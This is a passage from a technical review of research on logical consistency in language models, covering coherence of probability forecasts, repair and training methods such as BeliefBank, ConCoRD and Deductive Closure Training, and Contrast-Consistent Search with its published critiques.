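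To measure violations, the researchers treated the model's probabilities as market prices and calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In their market, a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from *p* to *p*′ earns log *p*′ − log *p* if that outcome occurs. For an event with probability *a* and a negation with probability *b*, the largest guaranteed profit is

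−2 log( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

This is 0 when *a* and *b* add up to 1, about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.043 when they are 0.7 and 0.5. It is also the gain that the accuracy theorem guarantees under the logarithmic score, because the trader's best new prices are the nearest coherent probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different prompting methods. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' consistency violations and their Brier scores for some of the checks. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

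| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "P and Q" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check may be more informative because it is harder to pass without knowledge. Always answering 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Much of the overall correlation may reflect better models being better at both tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined consistency measure. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical testing, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

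The pattern persists in newer models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in each of four ranges or in combinations of them. The average profit a bettor could guarantee against a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The rankings by coherence and accuracy largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. But the models differed little in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, even though the guaranteed profit varied a hundredfold.

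Incoherence also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it got all 14 questions in one prompt, and less coherent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs.

Comparisons between models don't show whether a given model's inconsistent answers are the inaccurate ones. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested this with problems whose exact answers were known. In one kind, the model estimated how likely a claim was, given reports from a source that might be careful or careless. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was careless. Combining these separate estimates should give the direct one.

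In all seven models, the size of the gap between the two routes correlated with the size of the error, at 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this is arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show which estimate to change. Where the gaps were large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were usually worse than its combined ones, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the combined answers were usually worse. Always using the same route would therefore help some models and harm others.

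### Does forcing consistency improve the forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues also built a system that repairs forecasts. It sends GPT-4o mini a question and one or more logically related questions, adjusts the answers to the nearest coherent probabilities, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. Repairing for negation and paraphrase made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

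This result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error across the related questions, but the system returns only one of the answers, and that one may get worse. The guaranteed gains are also small. The researchers counted a pair such as 0.5 and 0.6 as a violation, but repairing it lowers the total squared error of the two answers by only 0.005.

Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on forecasting questions with reinforcement learning. The training did not target consistency, but it reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall. Violations of the "P and Q" rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

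Yuan and colleagues compare the two goals most directly. They had GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast 1,587 questions from a public benchmark, along with related questions that another model wrote. They then tried several ways of improving the forecasts, including training a smaller model to revise each group of related forecasts. They measured accuracy only on the benchmark questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules that probabilities sum to 1 |
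|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Model trained on outcomes and consistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, without the consistency term | −9.7% | −52% |
| Same as the full method, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Both methods that achieved perfect coherence did worse than averaging ten forecasts, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Removing the consistency term from training made no significant difference to the trained model's accuracy, so its improvement came from elsewhere. The model had learned from real outcomes and could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without the reasoning, it improved accuracy about as much as the simple repair did, which suggests that the numbers alone contain little information about which forecast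 is wrong. The consistency term made the forecasts much more coherent without measurably reducing accuracy, which helps anyone who has to base decisions on several of them.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a training penalty, since calculating it requires no gold labels. Andrews presents it as an addition to other training signals, because a model can be coherent and still have very inaccurate probabilities. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% receives no penalty.

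The accuracy theorem suggests that a penalty for incoherence would be safer if combined with a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts, which Yuan and colleagues also used. If training used no outcomes, minimising the two penalties together would approximate the nearest repair, the only kind that the theorem generally supports. The second penalty would prevent the model from becoming coherent by becoming confidently wrong. The guarantee would cover only the total error on the training questions, and the gain would be limited by how incoherent the model was at the start.

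## Checking stored facts against their logical consequences

The accuracy theorem does not cover plain yes/no answers, so repairing a contradiction between them can make a model less accurate, as in the whale example. Researchers first repaired such contradictions with a separate program that collected the model's answers and changed some of them. Later methods fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers or trained it directly on the rules.

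### Flipping the cheapest answers

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, stored the answers of Macaw, a small question-answering model, in a memory outside the model. Each stored answer has a label, true or false, and a weight, which is the model's confidence in it. Each rule connecting the claims also has a weight. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then searches for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty:

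penalty = confidences of the flipped answers + weights of the broken rules

For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to the four claims below. Three rules apply, each with a weight of 1: any animal that suckles its young is a mammal, no mammal is a fish, and no mammal has gills.

| Claim | Right answer | Confidence in "yes" | After repair | Confidence, second case | After repair, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
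| Whales are mammals | yes | 0.9 | yes | 0.6 | no |
| Whales suckle their young | yes | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | no |
| Whales are fish | no | 0.7 | no | 0.7 | yes |
| Whales have gills | no | 0.6 | no | 0.6 | yes |

The original answers break two rules, for a penalty of 2. Rejecting "fish" and "gills" gives a penalty of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Rejecting "mammals" requires rejecting "suckle their young" too, for a penalty of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. The solver chooses the lowest penalty, so it rejects "fish" and "gills", which corrects both errors.

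The second case differs only in the model's confidence that whales are mammals, which is 0.6 instead of 0.9. The penalty for rejecting the two true claims is now 1.2, so the solver rejects them and keeps the two false ones. The rules are all true and both repaired sets obey them, but the first set is completely right and the second completely wrong.

Kassner and colleagues found that the solver corrected some of Macaw's answers and made others wrong. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate". But it also changed Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Several weak rules linked having a tail or catching mice to being a cat, and together they outweighed a strong rule against it.

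Repair raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% on 12,525 claims about 85 animals and plants. Consistency here is the share of rules the answers obey, counting only rules whose first claim the model accepts. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 69.3% to 85.8%. F1 combines the share of true claims that the model accepts with the share of accepted claims that are true.

The kind of error Macaw made helps explain this large gain. It accepted about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true. Some of the false claims it accepted were bizarre, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. Claims like these probably had little support from the model's other answers, while the true claims about an animal supported one another.

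The test also favoured the method. The researchers labelled some claims about each animal or plant by hand and derived the remaining labels by applying the same rules they gave the solver. They also used 1,072 labelled facts about seven other entities to set the weights of the rules. The solver therefore had considerable outside information about the right answers, although the model had not been trained on them.

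A second part of BeliefBank added Macaw's related earlier answers to the prompt. This raised F1 to 79.5% without the solver and 86.6% with it. But it could also spread mistakes: when the prompt included Macaw's earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

### Where the rules come from

Writing rules by hand is slow, and the rules contain knowledge the model may lack. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced handwritten rules with a second model, which other researchers had trained to judge whether one statement entails or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, multiplies the odds of the chosen answers by a penalty for each conflict between them.

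In the ConCoRD paper's example, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.9 for Georgia and 0.5 for Afghanistan, and gives Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan. These probabilities correspond to odds of 9, 1 and 0.67. If the entailment model assigns a 95% probability to a conflict between the two Tbilisi answers, choosing both scores 9 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.45. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan scores 9 × 0.67 = 6, so ConCoRD changes the Afghanistan answer to Kabul.

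On the BeliefBank claims, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 for one version of Macaw and from 0.855 to 0.931 for a larger one. The hand-written rules, used in the same way, raised it to 0.862 and 0.905. For the smaller model, the rules produced more consistent answers than ConCoRD did (0.934 against 0.920), but ConCoRD's answers were more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it may help to estimate the rules and drop the doubtful ones instead of rigidly applying a fixed list.

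ConCoRD also needs a setting for how much weight to give the model's original answers relative to the entailment model's judgments. At one extreme it keeps every original answer, and at the other it considers only consistency. The researchers chose the value using labelled examples, and the best value varied from task to task. So although ConCoRD needs no hand-written rules, it still relies on another model's training and on some labelled examples.

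*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) came closer to using only the model's own beliefs. Its system, REFLEX, prompts a model to explain why each possible answer to a question might be true. It then checks whether the model accepts each statement and inference step in the explanation, and prompts it to explain those statements in turn. This builds a network of more than 350 statements per question, which a MaxSAT solver repairs.

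For instance, the model at first marked as false the claim that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it marked as true the claims that heating ice makes it melt and that melting ice results in a puddle, so the solver changed the first answer to "true". Overall, REFLEX made the beliefs more consistent by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing the accuracy of the answers. The abstract doesn't report an accuracy gain like BeliefBank's or ConCoRD's. REFLEX was tested on different questions from the other two systems, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the suspicion that much of the earlier gain came from outside rules. REFLEX also had some outside help, because its model was specifically trained to generate and judge entailments.

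### Deductive Closure Training

All three systems leave the model unchanged, so they have to repeat the repair whenever someone asks a new question. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used a similar repair to produce training data. The deductive closure of a set of claims is everything that follows from it. The method has five steps:

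1. Start with a claim, called a seed, which comes either from a trusted source or from the model.
2. Prompt the model to write claims that the seed implies and claims that contradict it.
3. Ask the model how probable it is that each claim is true, including the seed.
4. Consider every way of labelling the claims true or false, discard the inconsistent ones, and choose the most probable of the rest.
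5. Fine-tune the model on the claims labelled true. For fact-checking tasks, also train it to call the rejected claims false.

With one implication and one contradiction, step 4 leaves the same five of eight combinations as in the earlier example with three claims about whales. For example, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to the false seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.3 to the implication "The UK is famous for country music", and 0.8 to the contradiction "Country music originated in the United States".

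If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the other two claims can each take their more likely label, which scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore labels the seed false, although the model originally rated it more likely to be true.

The outcome is different if the same mistake affects all three answers. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, accepting the seed scores 0.294 and rejecting it scores 0.196. Fine-tuning then entrenches the mistake by teaching the model the false seed and its false implication.

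Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. They used CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people and things. In the unsupervised setting, the model wrote its own seeds. In the supervised setting, the researchers drew 20 labelled claims and used the true ones as seeds, keeping their labels fixed. The semi-supervised setting combined the training data from both.

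| Setting | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Prompt with a few labelled examples | 71.7% |
| Unsupervised | Seeds only | 80.0% |
| Unsupervised | Seeds, implications and contradictions | 83.5% |
| Unsupervised | Same, without the consistency check | 77.5% |
| Supervised | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.2% |
| Supervised | Deductive Closure Training | 80.6% |
| Supervised | Same, with the model double-checking each inference | 81.7% |
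| Semi-supervised | Both sets of training data | 84.9% |

The unsupervised method improved accuracy by almost 12 percentage points without gold labels for any of its training claims, although its prompts included a few labelled examples. More than 8 of those points came from training on the seeds alone, without implications or contradictions. The remaining gain, from 80.0% to 83.5%, was not statistically significant.

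*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) also suggests that a model can benefit from its own judgments without any logical inference. Fine-tuning models on text they had written and judged factual often worked better than fine-tuning them on text known to be factual.

The consistency check did seem to matter once the training data included implications and contradictions, since accuracy was 6 points lower without it. The researchers examined 100 implications and contradictions that the model generated in the supervised setting, and only 74 were valid. Having the model double-check its inferences removed about two-thirds of them, and 82% of the rest were valid.

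Akyürek and colleagues also used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, for example that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The untrained model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. Training on seeds alone reduced this to 20.4%, and the full method reduced it to 19.2%. Training with contradictions but no implications reduced it to 12.0%, but did not make the model more accurate than training on seeds alone (72.0% compared with 72.2%).

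The paper proves that the method improves accuracy under certain conditions, but only for a simplified version that omits the consistency check. The proof relies instead on the model's answers to seed questions being mostly correct and helping it answer other questions. Suppose the seed answers are right with probability at least *p*\*, and seeing a right answer to a related question multiplies the model's chance of answering the target question correctly by at least 1/*p*\* on average. Then training on the generated answers does not make the right answer less likely. For example, if seed answers are right 80% of the time, a right one must raise a 50% chance on the target question to at least 62.5% to rule out a loss, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and any larger increase guarantees a gain.

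Pres and colleagues compare Deductive Closure Training to one round of posterior regularization, which moves a model towards the nearest distribution that satisfies the logical rules. Which distribution is nearest depends on the probabilities the model assigned beforehand, unless a trusted source sets some of the labels.

Keeping the labels fixed makes the method useful for teaching a model new facts, but it spreads false claims as well as true ones. One of the paper's tests used false facts so that the model could not have already learned the answers. After ten such edits, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave answers consistent with the new facts on 0.7% of questions about their consequences. Deductive Closure Training raised this to 20.0%, or 41.7% when the model first listed related facts. Given the false claim that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo,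 a sport popular in Finland, the model inferred that he was born there.

### Training on the rules themselves

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, skipped the solver and turned each rule into a quantity that training can reduce, called the semantic loss:

loss = −log P(the rule holds)

The probability that a rule holds comes from the probabilities of the model's answers, treated as independent. For example, the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" fails only when the answer is "yes" to "flower" and "no" to "mortal". If the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.8 and "mortal" 0.4, the rule fails with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and holds with probability 0.52.

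Training can raise this by making the model more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the loss can therefore make a model less factual. Its solution is to add known facts to the rules. If the loss also requires that daffodils are flowers, the only acceptable combination is "yes" to both, which has a probability of 0.32, and training can raise it only by making both answers more likely. This removes the ambiguity but requires gold labels as well as outside rules.

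Training Macaw with logical rules and facts about seven entities from BeliefBank raised its F1 on claims about 85 other entities from 0.81 to 0.96, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reached only 0.03, because about 90% of the training claims were false and the model learned to reject almost everything. But when the training set included three-quarters of all the facts, including ones that the rules would otherwise have to supply, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.97 and training with the rules reached 0.95. The rules made up for missing labels but gave no advantage in accuracy once there were enough.

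Results for Llama-2-7B depend heavily on the choice of rules. The last two columns give the share of each kind of rule that the model's own answers obeyed.

| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Implications | Opposite answers to a claim and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Labelled facts only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
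| Implication rule and known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All of these rules and known facts | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model with the highest accuracy gave the same answer to almost every claim and its negation. A model that accepts both can still score well on a test that asks only about the original claims, so its accuracy of 0.98 probably overstates what it learned. Training on all the rules together gave a better balance, with lower accuracy on this test but far fewer contradictions.

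The gains extended to facts outside the training set. Besides the 85 new animals and plants, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and cars, and tested it on 432 subcategories. F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.47 for the model without this training but with examples in its prompt. These new facts were closely related to the training facts, though, since a subcategory usually shares the properties of its category.

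The evidence for more distant facts is weaker. Models trained on BeliefBank also became more consistent on EntailmentBank, a separate collection of linked statements, for example that melting ice undergoes a phase change and keeps the same mass. But every statement in that test was true, and the test measured only whether the model accepted a conclusion after accepting its premises. A model could therefore get a perfect score by accepting every statement or by rejecting every statement.

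*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives results for the same loss on puzzles and images rather than a language model's stored facts. Adding the loss to training with gold labels changed average F1 by only 0 to 0.02 when the rules were correct. The largest gains, 0.11 to 0.15, were on sudoku, where the outputs of a network trained without the rules satisfied them only 11% of the time. Larger gains on sudoku make sense because its rules exclude almost every wrong grid, whereas a rule such as "no mammal is a fish" allows many wrong sets of beliefs.

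Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) object to logical training for a different reason. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, they point out that a valid conclusion from true premises can still mislead. For example, "tariffs on France will rise by 10%" logically implies "tariffs on France or some other European countries will rise by 10%". But most people hearing the second statement would infer that other countries might be affected, which the first gives no reason to believe. They worry that training models to follow formal logic, as Calanzone and colleagues do, could make the models worse at noticing such misleading implications. They offer no experiment showing that this happens, and their objection concerns what readers infer more than whether the model's answers are true.

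Recent models still contradict themselves even when one answer follows from the others by definition. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, whether AI conversations violated any of 57 rules of conduct. Breaking one rule means breaking the set, so a model's verdict on the whole set should follow from its verdicts on each rule. The two conflicted in roughly 40 to 80% of conversations, almost always because the model was more lenient when it saw all the rules together. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the same advice against the whole set.

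Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to make its verdicts on the whole set match its separate verdicts, which substantially reduced the conflict. They consider it equally valid to train the separate verdicts to match those on the whole set. This would also make the model more consistent, but by making its separate verdicts more lenient.

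## Contrast-Consistent Search: looking for truth in contradictory pairs

A model trained on human writing may repeat a popular misconception so consistently that comparing its answers never exposes the mistake. The network may still contain information that the claim is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read that information directly from inside the network, without using gold labels or the model's own answers.

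Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes while it processes a text. CCS leaves the model unchanged and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to turn activations into a probability that the text is true. The training relies on one rule, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. The checks for forecasters included the same rule.

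### How the method works

CCS has four steps:

1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻).
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train the probe on the pairs.

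The two texts in a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. Step 3, normalisation, removes the difference in the last word. Without it, the probe could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. It would then satisfy the rule perfectly while answering "yes" to every question.

The probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the output depends on how far a text lies along that direction. Training looks for the direction with the lowest average loss:

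loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first part, the consistency term, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. It penalises a probe that gives both answers a high probability or both a low one, but not one that gives 0.5 to everything. The second part, the confidence term, rules this out because it is small only when at least one probability is close to 0. The confidence term would not work alone, since a probe could minimise it by giving 0 to both answers.

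| *p*("Yes" text) | *p*("No" text) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. A probe that labels every true text false and every false text true gets the same loss as one that labels every text correctly. Training can therefore sort the questions into two groups, but it can't determine which group has the answer "yes".

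Burns and colleagues decided which group held the true statements by scoring both possibilities against the gold labels and reporting the better score. This makes little difference to a high score but inflates a low one. On 400 test questions, pure guessing would average about 52% under this scoring, and a probe could never score below 50%. They also described a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group that claim falls into is the false one. This method depends on the model and the probe handling combined claims correctly.

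### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, identifying the topic of a text and choosing the more plausible cause of an event. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, or asking the model the question without giving it examples. Because models often favour one answer regardless of the question, they also calibrated the zero-shot answers so that the model chose each option half the time. The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

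| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Largest-variation direction | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

On average, CCS was 4 points more accurate than calibrated prompting and more than 8 points more accurate than uncalibrated prompting, which scored 62.8%. T5 alone accounts for over half of the 4-point gain. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much between differently worded prompts.

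Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that telescopes work by reflecting beams from the eye. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was evidently using something other than the model's final answers. It is less clear that the model represented the right answers internally and was misled into giving wrong ones. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual text rather than from its falsehood.

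Little of this success came from consistency, as the column for the largest-variation direction shows. That method uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction along which the differences between the two activations in each pair vary most. It uses the same pairs and normalisation as CCS but has no rule about probabilities, and it came within about a point of CCS. When two texts are identical except for the answer, and normalisation has removed the effect of the answer word, the biggest remaining difference is often that one text is true and the other is false.

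The experiments also gave CCS some help that it might not get in a real application. The researchers balanced each dataset so that both answers were right equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the method can fail when the labels are unbalanced.

Normalisation explains why. Suppose one activation is 1 for true texts and 0 for false ones. If "yes" is right half the time, the two texts in a pair still differ by 1 on this activation after normalisation. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.2 on the questions where "yes" is right, because normalisation subtracts an average of 0.9 from the "Yes" texts and 0.1 from the "No" texts. If "yes" is always right, normalisation removes the difference.

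### Every yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that few features in a model other than truth would satisfy its rule. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on the method, still interprets the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not support this interpretation.

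Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe that ignores the truth and reports this feature:

*p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*)

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 too. The loss is therefore the lowest possible, the same as for a probe that answers every question correctly. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and all of them can reach this minimum.

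A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. For any probe and any other set of answers, another probe gives those answers and has the same loss. This new probe is the same as the old one, except that wherever the old one disagrees with the chosen answers, both of its probabilities change from p to 1 − p. For this proof, Farquhar and colleagues first corrected the confidence term, which rewarded probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so that it treats both alike.

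The ambiguity extends beyond which group is "yes", because reversing any subset of the answers, not just all of them, leaves the loss unchanged. The negation rule connects each claim only to its own negation, so it excludes no combination of answers to different questions. The rules for the whale beliefs also allowed more than one combination, but they excluded three of the eight.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can use only information that the activations encode linearly, and they may contain nothing about the number of letters. So whether CCS finds truth in practice depends on which features the model represents and how strongly.

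### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using positive and negative film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS classified the reviews accurately without these words, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they were added. In many runs, the probe instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, and PCA did the same.

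This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and break the consistency rule. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Models may also represent combinations of features, such as whether a text has either "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". A probe for that combination would give these outputs:

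| Added word | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is 0. The probe classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative. Normalisation doesn't remove the combination, because its average is 0.5 for both the "positive" and the "negative" texts.

Real datasets seldom contain random words like "banana", so another experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This suggests that CCS can pick up a character's beliefs instead of the model's own, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the probes detect only whether the word Alice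 uses matches the answer at the end of the text.

A third experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gives a wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the right answers. PCA was less affected, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, stayed accurate.

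Probes trained on gold labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. But CCS had no way to select them over a more prominent feature.

### Is truth one of only a few strong features?

Farquhar and colleagues discuss Burns's reply to the worry that features other than truth may fit the rule. Burns argued that if there are only a few such features, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. The theorem doesn't refute this, because it covers every conceivable feature, while a linear probe can find only those that the model represents.

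Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Adding more logical rules might exclude "Banana", but a character with coherent beliefs would satisfy them too. This is the alternative systems objection to BonJour's theory, applied to characters instead of systems of belief.

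Even a short list of features could be hard to choose from. A few easy questions with known answers would rule out a feature like "Banana", but they would not distinguish what is true from what a well-informed person would say, because the two agree on every question that people can answer. They differ only where people are wrong, which is where an unsupervised method would be most useful.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) provide evidence for both sides. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B, removing each part of the loss in turn.

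| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Countries of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which contains the logical rule, contributes surprisingly little. Probes trained on consistency alone still failed when other methods were used to stop them from giving 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem explain that along a direction where the activations hardly vary, every output is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with large variation. In these datasets, such directions usually represent truth, because the researchers built the pairs to differ in truth and little else.

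Schouten and Bloem tested CCS on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in which the two statements in a pair can also differ in how pleasant they are. A typical item asks what happened after a man cut in front of someone in a long line: "I confronted him" or "I smiled at him". CCS usually scored close to chance. When they replaced its training with a calculation that gives a ranked list of directions, the top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

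This partly supports Burns's reply, since truth was near the top of a short list. But the researchers identified what the top direction meant by reading examples, and they needed gold labels to measure how well the second one worked. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, had already warned that readers were reading too much into the original results. Farquhar and colleagues note that Roger also built several different probes, all with low loss and high accuracy, so even the features that resemble truth may not be unique.

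### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each pair, clustered pairs with similar averages, and normalised each cluster separately.

In the "Banana" experiment, both texts in a pair end in the same word, so their average still reflects that word, and the pairs form a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. Within the "Banana" cluster, the misleading combination is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" one, so subtracting each group's average removes it. The difference between true and false texts remains because the clustering doesn't sort pairs by their right answers. Each pair contains one true text and one false one, so averaging the pair cancels that difference before clustering.

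| Experiment on Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
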